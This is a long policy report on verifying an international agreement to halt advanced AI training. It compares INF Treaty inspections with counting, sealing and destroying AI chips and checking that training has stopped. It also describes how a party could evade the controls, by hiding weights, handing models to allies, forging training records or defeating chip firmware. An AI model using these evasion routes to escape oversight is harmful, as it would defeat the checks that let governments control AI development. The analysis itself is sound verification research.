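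In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, to run code on a server belonging to NEAR AI, which sells sealed computing. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker could have watched users' requests as the server handled them, including requests in its confidential mode. The company explained that sealed hardware keeps out the operator and the host but doesn't protect against a flaw in the program running inside. Both powers would therefore have to examine every line of the successor's software before training and approve each update.

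The parties could also limit how much data leaves the building. If all outgoing cables together carry no more than one megabit a second, sending out the 1.05-terabyte model takes 97 days, or half that if a thief first compresses it to 4 bits per weight. The parties would need to find and meter every cable before the first checkpoint exists, and to search people at the door, since a drive holding the whole model fits in a pocket.

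A limit on outgoing data restricts use of the model. A service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits a second, which is enough to transmit the full weights in three days. Inspectors would then have to check that the outgoing data are the model's answers, for instance by rerunning a sample of the requests.

A model's genuine answers are also enough to distill a copy. The 100 billion tokens in the earlier example of a flagship and its distilled copy come to 400 gigabytes, which would take 37 days to send at the limit of one megabit per second.

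## How missiles were destroyed under inspection: the INF Treaty

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of weapon in front of each other's inspectors. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It gave the two countries three years to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

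### Declaring and counting

Before signing, the United States and the Soviet Union each listed their missiles, launchers and support equipment as of 1 November 1987, and both updated their lists when the treaty took effect. The lists gave the coordinates and a diagram of every site, and the length, diameter and weight of every type of missile. The updated Soviet list had 5,439 items at 130 sites and the American list had 2,332 items at 31, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency.

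Inspectors had from 1 July to 29 August 1988 to check the lists on site. A team of up to ten gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the team there. The first American team chose a base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia that housed the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads. The base commander told the inspectors how many items he had and where they were. The team spent about eight hours checking, and both sides' team leaders signed a report.

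Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container on the site that was big enough to hold a banned item. They could examine smaller ones only from outside. This let them search everywhere a missile could be, while the hosts kept the contents of smaller spaces private.

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* concludes that the visits generally confirmed the lists. But inspectors were allowed to visit only the places on the lists, so they could confirm that a declaration was correct but not that it was complete. They also left it to their governments to judge compliance. In the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*, an official of the agency explained that inspectors recorded their findings and sent them to Washington, which judged whether the other side was complying.

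### Burning, cutting and launching

The two countries took their missiles to twelve named sites, eight Soviet and four American. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) prescribed how to destroy each type. Soviet crews could blow up an SS-20 in its canister or burn its stages, and then had to burn, crush or blow up whatever was left of the motors. American crews cut their cruise missiles in half lengthwise. Crews also had to cut a piece off each launcher's chassis and make most of the cuts away from the assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together.

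The Soviet Union also destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them without warheads. The protocol barred both countries from collecting data on such launches, beyond what range safety required, and from putting instruments on the stages they burned. These rules kept the countries from using the destruction to test missiles. Before each elimination, an inspector confirmed the type and number of missiles and could ask to see inside the canisters.

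The Soviet Union had far more missiles to destroy, so the treaty limited what each side could still have partway through. After 29 months, neither side was allowed to have deployed launchers that could together fire more than 171 warheads at once, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20s. Richter calls this reciprocity of results. The two sides didn't have to match each other missile for missile, and neither could keep a large lead by destroying its missiles slowly.

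A base or depot could close once its owner had removed the missiles and equipment, demolished the launch structures and stopped all related work. The other side then had 60 days to inspect it. According to *INF Closeout Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history, the owner could use a closed site for another purpose. The Soviet Union turned several SS-20 bases into bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed.

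After the first 90 days, each side could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over 13 years. The teams could choose only from the listed sites, although Richter describes the visits as possible "anytime, anywhere".

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The inspectors also had to make sure that nobody was building more of the banned missiles. This was difficult at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of the history, the second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of the SS-25 was 3.07. An inspector checking a closed SS-25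 canister for an SS-20 therefore had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres.

The treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans monitored Votkinsk, and the Soviets monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Neither team could enter the plant it monitored. They patrolled the perimeter and measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk, the Americans could also X-ray missile canisters and have one opened eight times a year.

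Eight openings a year is a small sample. If Votkinsk had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one had been a disguised SS-20, the openings alone would have had a 10% chance of finding it. If ten had been disguised, the chance of finding at least one would have been 67%. The X-ray machine, CargoScan, was therefore the more important check.

CargoScan, the X-ray system at Votkinsk, also caused the worst quarrel of the early years. In March 1990, Soviet officials said they had not yet agreed that it was ready, and sent three missile railcars away without letting the Americans X-ray them. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the administration feared critics would use the dispute against the new arms treaties it hoped to sign that year. Experts from both countries met at Votkinsk for five days and agreed on technical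 changes, and by the end of the month the Americans were X-raying the railcars. The gate monitoring worked well enough that the United States continued it at Votkinsk from 1995 under START, a later treaty on strategic missiles, according to the US defence agency DTRA.

### What the two countries kept

The protocol let the owner remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance system before a missile reached the elimination site. Richter notes that the treaty had no rules for counting, verifying or dismantling warheads. The two countries therefore destroyed the means of delivery but kept the nuclear explosives, the missile designs and the engineers who understood them.

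They could accept this because a warhead needs something to carry it, and the treaty banned both the production and the flight-testing of new missiles in the class. The weights of an AI system are roughly like the warhead, since they do nothing without chips to run on. An agreement that destroyed chips and ignored weights would follow the INF pattern but leave a larger gap, because chips are general-purpose. A state that kept its weights could run them on any large enough set of suitable chips, including those the agreement had left to banks or hospitals.

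### Missiles that the Soviet Union had given away

The SS-23 was a Soviet missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. Moscow declared 239 of them and, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), destroyed the last of these on 27 October 1989. On 23 February 1990, the US government told Congress that the Soviet Union had eliminated all 957 of its shorter-range missiles, a category that included the SS-23. Within days, according to an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1990), the East German press revealed that East Germany had up to 24 more. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria then admitted that they had some too.

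The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that the Soviet Union transferred 72 SS-23s, 24 to each of three countries, two years before signing the treaty. If so, the inspectors had counted only 239 of 311 SS-23s and had no access to the other 23%.

Henry Hyde, an American congressman, treated the affair as a failure of verification in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990). He was right that neither inspectors nor satellites had alerted Washington. But the Soviet declaration may have been accurate, because the treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles, and the SS-23s in question belonged to other states by then. American officials said that a transfer after the agreement would have been a violation. Others told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the missiles had probably just got lost. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had theirs in 1997, after the treaty's elimination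 period had ended. Richter reports that the governments that owned the missiles decided to get rid of them, and that the last were gone by 2002, without INF inspections.

An AI agreement would be much easier to evade this way. A government could give its flagship model to an ally or a friendly company before signing, and then truthfully declare that it had no copies left. The definition of a covered system would have to include any model a party had ever held, and the countries that received such models would have to accept inspections too.

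### The dispute over the 9M729

The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban on the missiles continued. In the 2010s the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists some of the evidence the United States said it had given Russia, including the names of the companies that made the missile, the coordinates of its tests and an account of Russian attempts to disguise the programme. The United States put the missile's range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied any violation and accused the United States of cheating.

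Under one proposal, Russia would show American inspectors the 9M729 missile, and the United States would show Russian inspectors its Mk-41 launchers in Romania. The blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018) called this a fine idea but did not expect it to resolve the dispute. An inspector can measure a missile's length in a hangar, but its range also depends on its engine and how much fuel it carries. Similarly, a low test score is weak evidence that an AI model stays under an agreed limit.

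The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and gave formal notice on 2 February 2019. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's report.

*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that settling such disputes often depends more on politics than on technique. The two INF disputes fit this. In 1990 both governments wanted further treaties, and their experts settled the X-ray dispute within weeks. By 2018 the dispute over the 9M729 missile was in its fifth year, and neither detailed evidence nor the offer of inspections had ended it.

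### Missiles, chips and weights

| Feature | INF missile | AI chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Several metres long, with a special vehicle | Small singly, but a large cluster fills a building | A file that fits on one drive |
| Counting | Thousands of separate objects | Millions of separate objects | Any number of identical copies |
| Production bottleneck | A few assembly plants | A few advanced factories | Training needs a large cluster, but copying doesn't |
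| Visibility from space | Bases, launch pads and test flights | Large data centres, but not single chips | None |
| Cost of one more | A new missile from the factory | A new chip from the factory | Minutes on an ordinary computer |

Model weights fail on every row of the table except the cost of making the first copy. The 1.05-terabyte model, compressed to half its size, fits on a memory card as big as a fingernail. If the INF size rule applied to weights, inspectors could search anything big enough to hold that card, which would include every pocket and desk drawer in the country.

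The treaty's gradual schedule wouldn't work for weights either, though two rivals could reduce their chips in equal steps. When the Soviet Union had destroyed half its SS-20s, it had half as many to fire. A power that has deleted nine of its ten copies of a model can still do everything it could do before, so it gives up nothing until it deletes the last one.

Stored weights also stay usable longer than hidden missiles. Missiles need maintenance and trained crews, and the treaty's ban on flight tests would gradually have made a hidden force less reliable. A file of weights kept in a safe for ten years runs as well as it did when it was stored, provided that the drive still works and the owner has chips.

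Satellites helped the INF inspectors because the treaty forbade each side to hide its missiles from the other's satellites. Each side could also ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the garage roofs at one base and display the missiles or launchers, to help tell permitted SS-25s from banned missiles. The host had six hours to comply and had to leave the roofs open for twelve. A satellite can find a large data centre, but even with the roof open, its images would show only racks of machines, not which AI model they were running.

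Human inspectors would also pose a greater risk in AI verification than they did under the INF Treaty. Richter reports that the INF teams learned a good deal about each other's forces, operations and doctrines, which both governments tolerated. Harack (2026), the lead researcher of the Oxford study of data-centre verification, argues in *AI Verification* that computer code can do better than human observers because its designers can make it delete everything except the result. Such code would have been convenient for missile inspections, but it is close to necessary for inspecting model weights, because an inspector could take home a complete copy.

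Chips fit the INF pattern much better. Nobody can copy them, most of the advanced ones come from a few factories where inspectors could watch the gates, and destroying one leaves the owner with one fewer. Checking large numbers of them also looks feasible. The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 200 people on its list of travelling inspectors. If 200 inspectors each checked one chip a minute, they could check a million chips in about ten eight-hour days.

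Chips are harder to verify than missiles in one respect. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so a single SS-20 in Soviet hands after May 1991 would have proved a violation. Inspectors at Votkinsk could also use a 20-centimetre difference to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. An AI agreement would have to leave many chips in civilian use, and a chip that runs a banned model looks exactly like one that runs a permitted model.

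## Destroying, converting or counting the chips

Even if inspectors can't rule out hidden weights, the parties can limit the hardware that could run them by destroying chips, converting them to permitted uses, or monitoring them. Each option requires a count first, because nobody can tell whether a party has given up all its chips without knowing how many it had.

### Counting chips from sales

Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents. A chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Assuming a three-month lag between sale and use, it estimates that about 16 million were running.

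Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits the revenue from AI computing hardware between chip models, using what executives say about earnings, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. It attributes about $126 billion to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That gives 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the number at 4 million, excluding China. For the newer Blackwell generation, the method gives 2.54 million chips, about 15% below Huang's figure of 3 million.

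Most figures in Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. The database is also subject to clerical error. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in subtracting Oracle's chips that had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Inspectors could do much better if an agreement required sellers to hand over shipping records with serial numbers, which inspectors could check against the factories' own records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading designers use. An H100 contains 80 gigabytes of specialised memory, so inspectors would ask where any memory went that a factory had shipped but that appeared in no declared chip.

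The count also has to match the chips actually in the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a few owners could account for most of the chips. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, has many more owners. One of them, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 were smuggled.

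These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

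The estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China rests on two calculations. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts for false allegations and assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a rate based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each sells, which gives about 700,000. Both depend on rough guesses. For 2024, the low ends of the seller figures (38 sellers with 204 chips each) multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends (150 sellers with 12,000 each) to 1.8 million.

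Other evidence points to smuggling on a similar scale. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

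Smuggled chips would complicate a baseline declaration even if the Chinese government were honest. American records would place these chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Beijing may not know about all of them, since selling them is legal in China and the buyers had reason to be discreet. A dishonest government could leave them out without contradicting American records. The parties could offer an amnesty for smuggled chips listed in the first declaration, which would at least remove the penalty for declaring them.

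### What a 5% error means

Five per cent of 20 million is one million H100-equivalents. An H100 does about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic now common in AI work. If the chips run at half their peak speed, the assumption that MIRI's researchers use, a million of them do

$$10^6 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5 = 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

They would reach MIRI's $10^{24}$ limit on new training in about 17 minutes. Training the flagship in the earlier distillation example, which took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, would take six days. Both times assume that all the chips work together, which a million chips scattered among thousands of basements couldn't do.

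A single worldwide percentage also hides how unevenly the chips are spread. According to *AI chips*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That is roughly 14.4 million and 2 million H100-equivalents. A million undeclared H100-equivalents would be about 7% of the American stock but about half of China's.

If inspectors were allowed to miss 5% of each country's chip stock, the United States could hide 720,000 H100-equivalents and China 100,000. China would probably object. A common limit of 100,000 would be fairer, but inspectors would then have to count the American stock to within 0.7%.

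### MIRI's article on existing chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft with the training thresholds, has separate articles on existing and new chips. The first covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task. The article therefore covers three standard eight-chip servers in one building.

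Each party has 120 days to find all its clusters and gather them in declared facilities. By the same deadline it must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the treaty's technical body must approve the move. Parties may not split a cluster into smaller ones to escape the rule.

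The draft counts a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and it forbids parties from destroying chips unsupervised. Otherwise, a party could hide chips by falsely reporting them as broken or destroyed. If 1% of the world's stock failed each year, the failed chips would amount to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Large data centres can stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. MIRI's researchers chose a limit of 16 chips partly because lower limits are harder to enforce. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. The difficulty matters most when a party is hiding its chips.

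They also considered a staged version, in which parties would declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days, sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give a cheating party longer to move chips out of the larger sites.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ways to check where chips are. It rates tracing paperwork as low in effectiveness because companies can forge documents. It gives high ratings to site visits and to random return requests, in which the inspector names a few chips at short notice and the owner has to send them back. Return requests would work well with MIRI's register, since a party that had sent the listed chips elsewhere would have to retrieve them quickly. However, the ratings are for export controls on companies, and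 a government would have more help in cheating.

### MIRI's article on new chips

Inspectors can't keep an inventory up to date if new chips leave the factories uncounted. Under the production article, the technical body would monitor chip factories and the most important inputs. This looks feasible, according to the notes on the article at the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate specialised memory. Inspectors would watch these steps and then follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers.

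Parties could generally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders, which gives other countries a reason to join. The rules on factory equipment are stricter because a country could join the treaty, build up its own chip factories and then withdraw. Chips last only a few years, but the country could go on making new ones for much longer.

China already makes some of its own AI chips. *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is under Chinese jurisdiction, so inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count its chips at the source. The notes suggest banning the production of AI chips altogether if monitoring proves impossible. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that a factory made no AI chips, but the world would lose the benefit of new chips in permitted uses.

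### Destroying chips

To verify destruction, an inspector has to establish that the chip is on the register, that it works, and that it ends up in pieces too small to repair. She might be tempted to skip the second check. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the case, the men had allegedly shown inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers attached, in place of machines already on their way to China. Shredding the replicas would have destroyed the evidence of the fraud.

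Inspectors don't need to test every chip. If a party has replaced 5% of its declared chips with dummies, testing 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has replaced only one in a thousand, inspectors need to test 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore make the count of declared chips very accurate, but it can't detect a chip that was never on the register.

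Shredding the chips is the hardest option to reverse. A party that wanted its capacity back would have to buy or make new ones, which would be difficult if chip factories were monitored.

### Sealing chips and cutting their links

A cheaper option is to turn the chips off and leave them in place. Inspectors would count them, seal the racks and the power supply, and come back to check the seals. A power meter would help between visits. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a hall of 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts if switched on. A broken seal shows that the owner has entered the room, but it doesn't stop the chips from working.

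Inspectors can also leave chips running but cut the fast cables between them. Training a large model requires groups of chips to exchange updates constantly. Suppose each group has to send one byte for each of a model's 1.05 trillion weights after every training step. At 25 gigabits a second, the sending takes

$$\frac{1.05 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{25 \times 10^{9}} = 336\ \text{seconds}$$

per step, or more than a year for a run of 100,000 steps. But researchers have trained models with much rarer exchanges. If the groups swapped updates once every hundred steps, the sending would take four days.

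Inspectors can easily see whether the cables between servers are gone, but the owner can buy new ones. Removing the cables also affects permitted work. The 1.05-terabyte model doesn't fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory in an eight-chip H100 server, so if inspectors cut every link between servers, the joint successor would have to be smaller or compressed.

### Chips that run only approved models

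The most ambitious option is to replace existing chips with ones that can run only what the parties have approved. Before loading a model, such a chip could check that both parties had digitally signed its files. Scher and Thiergart say the parties might have to evaluate each other's chip designs and test the finished chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with building such features into chips.

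MIRI's draft uses an estimate of two to five years for developing on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state. Factories would then need about nine months to make as many chips of the new design as there are old ones, if they switched over entirely and the stock of chips kept doubling about every nine months. The old chips would still have to be destroyed or sealed.

### The sequence in the AI Futures scenario

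In the AI Futures Project's story, the governments sign a treaty at the end of 2027 that combines most of these measures. They plan eventually to run Consensus-1, the joint successor, on new "treaty-compliant" chips that can run nothing else, but the AIs estimate that making enough of them will take nearly a year. More precise checks on running chips are not ready to use everywhere either, so the governments begin with measures that inspectors can verify by looking.

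On the first day of 2028, operators shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors cut the fast cables at the clusters that stay on, and they remain on site. Intelligence agencies hope they have kept dark compute below 5% of the total. Later, technicians fit the large clusters with tamper-resistant "server verifiers", which let auditors confirm that nobody is training AI. The governments then lift the cable restrictions. The first compliant chips arrive by spring. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a "speed limit" replaces the ban on AI progress.

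An error in the inventory matters more after a deep shutdown. In the story, dark compute equals 5% of the original total. Once 90% of the chips are off, that is half as much as everything still running legally, and the dark chips still have their cables.

Making the new chips in a year is roughly consistent with the growth of real production, but only if the design is ready at the start. In the story, superhuman AIs plan the treaty and its chips, whereas MIRI estimates that people would need several years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, called the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he added that similar things often happen in the group's exercises.

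### The economic cost

Shutting down most AI compute would be very expensive. In the scenario, only 13% of AI compute had served outside users, so the operators could protect much of that service. Even so, companies limit customers' use and withdraw their most expensive models, the economy falls into disorder, and some people want to leave the treaty. A country whose businesses relied more on AI would lose more.

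The actual distribution of chips makes it harder to limit the economic damage of a shutdown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. A 90% shutdown would turn off 14.4 million. Even if that included every chip at all three companies, more than 10 million would have to come from elsewhere, and many of those do ordinary commercial work.

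Destroying the chips would add their price to the cost of dismantling. Nvidia alone earned about $260 billion from AI computing products between early 2022 and October 2025. MIRI's researchers suggest that the US government could take private chips by eminent domain, but it would have to pay fair compensation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. Readers who think the risk is far smaller, or that dismantlement would barely reduce it, have no reason to accept this argument.

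It is sometimes tempting to discount the loss because chips wear out anyway. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years. But when a stock grows 2.5 times a year, the share less than a year old is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2.5} = 60\%,$$

so most of the chips in a shredder would be nearly new. Wear is a better argument for banning new production, which would shrink the stock over several years without anyone destroying a working chip.

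A stronger reply is that the parties don't have to shut down so much. Under MIRI's article, chips in monitored buildings could go on running older models, and the main costs would be moving and supervising the chips. That depends on inspectors being able to check what running chips do. Baker and colleagues think monitoring devices could be fitted to many existing chips. In the AI Futures story, the interim measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand. If server verifiers had been ready on the first day, the governments could have avoided much of the shutdown, so developing them early looks cheap by comparison.

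### Turning converted chips back

Training the joint successor would require keeping only a small share of the chips. On the same assumptions as before, 100,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the stock at the end of 2025, could do $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in about 58 days. Serving the successor to the public would take far more chips. If it is meant to replace the services that each country's own models provided, both governments will want to convert most of their chips rather than destroy them.

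Converting the chips instead of destroying them makes a hidden copy of the weights dangerous again. The Soviet Union had to demolish the launch structures at its SS-20 bases before it could reuse them, but converting an ordinary chip to run the joint successor doesn't change the chip itself. An owner who kept the old flagship model on a drive could load it on the same hardware the same day.

A party could secretly take back a few chips at a time, in which case the other side depends on its monitoring of the site. Or it could expel the inspectors and take back all the chips at once. MIRI's researchers see concentrated sites as protection against an open break, because a rival can watch them more easily and, if necessary, disable them. But concentration would also help the party that breaks the agreement, because its chips would already be in a few large buildings with power and cooling.

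How long the reversal takes therefore matters as much as how many chips remain. An owner can break a seal in minutes and replace cables in days or weeks. Removing a monitoring device may be as quick as breaking a seal if the owner no longer cares about being caught. A signature check in the silicon should take much longer to defeat, although a state with good chip engineers might find a flaw in advance and keep it secret.

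The parties could reduce the risk by converting only as many chips as the successor's users need and shredding the rest. The country with more chips would find this hardest to accept, since it would give up more hardware. The parties could also put the successor's chips in jointly guarded buildings in several countries. Neither power could then convert all of them back by itself, though each could still seize the buildings in its own territory.

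## Checking that training has ended

The chips that run the joint successor could also train a new national model, so inspectors have to check what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Most of the methods that researchers have designed support only the claim that no large training run is under way at declared sites. Rivals need to know that none is under way anywhere, because a model trained at an undeclared site is just as dangerous.

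Governments that set compute thresholds currently rely on developers' own reports. They have to because no technical method for verifying training exists yet, according to a paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang on cryptographic proofs for training. The methods below are designs, prototypes and small experiments.

### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early, detailed scheme. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, which change after every step. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, would pause the chip at random moments, copy the weights to storage and record a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand.

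A fragment of weights tells an inspector nothing by itself, so the owner also has to keep a training record with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. Inspectors then test whether this record really leads to the fragment. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they repeat a few stretches between neighbouring checkpoints on computers that both sides trust. If the record gives checkpoint $W_{i+k}$ and the repeat gives $W'_{i+k}$, they accept the stretch when

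$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding noise.

This test comes from research on how a developer can prove that it trained a model, and other researchers have since forged records that pass it. Shavit's problem is harder, because the owner knows the true record and may be willing to use more compute to forge a record than to train the model. One of his remedies is to have the owner commit to the data and settings before the run starts, when it can't know which weights the chips will capture. He saw no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the training data don't exist until the run produces them.

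Inspectors would check a random sample of chips. If a fraction $q$ of the chips take part in a forbidden run, and each records $f$ snapshots a day on average, then $n$ inspections that each look back $T$ days will catch the run with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - q\,(1 - e^{-fT})\right)^n.$$

With Shavit's values of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day look-back, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding evidence. His calculation puts an H100 at about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 32 could do $10^{24}$ FLOP in a year. If they were spread among the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, inspectors would need to check about 1.5 million chips a year for a 90% chance of finding one. For a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the size of the flagship in the earlier example, they would need to check about 3,000 a year for the same chance.

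Shavit assumed that an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, catching a training run near MIRI's $10^{24}$ limit would take 1,500 inspectors, and the IAEA had about 280 in 2021. The scheme needs far fewer inspectors to catch large runs.

The scheme also depends on the chips' firmware. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to find the physical damage afterwards. Many older chips lack the necessary features. Some chips would need exemptions because they do work, such as climate modelling, that the firmware can't reliably distinguish from training. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor.

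### Limits on link speed

Scher and Thiergart consider it relatively promising to limit the links between chips. Inspectors would leave a group of perhaps 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry answers to users, which are short pieces of text, but is too slow for the updates that chips exchange in training. Cutting the fast cables between servers, which the parties might do when they convert chips, is a cruder form of this method.

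Suppose the group produces 20,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. That is 0.64 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would be more than enough. At that limit, the training update for the 1.05-trillion-weight model, which took 336 seconds at 25 gigabits a second in the earlier example, would take nearly ten days. The inspectors can check the cables by looking at them and need no access to the owner's code.

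A slow external link does not prevent training inside the group. At the same $10^{15}$ operations a second each, 128 chips would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days without sending any data out of the group. Smaller groups would take longer but would also be worse at running large models. Training methods that exchange smaller updates less often weaken the limit further.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also let inspectors restrict how fast chips calculate, how fast they read their memory and how precise their numbers are. If no available method gives enough assurance, its draft requires the owner to switch the chips off, with inspectors present to confirm that they stay off. Of these measures, only switching a chip off rules out all training on it, and it also prevents the chip from serving the joint successor.

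### Logging traffic at the building's edge

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from MIRI by Naci Cankaya, proposes moving the monitoring off the chip. It assumes that two rival powers will never trust the same chip, though each can trust its own.

A tap on the network cable would copy everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, and send the inspectors only hashes of it. The owner would keep the original traffic and a list of what each part of it was, such as an answer to a particular request. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to put the matching traffic, the weights and anything else needed to repeat the computation into a sealed room in the same building. Three sets of computers there, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, would repeat the work and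 compare results, and only an agreed verdict would leave the room.

A splitter made of plain glass fibre removes the need for a chip that both sides trust. It consists of two strands of fibre fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope, and it gives both sides the same signal. The owner can therefore see every bit that the inspectors' equipment sends out and confirm that it contains no secrets.

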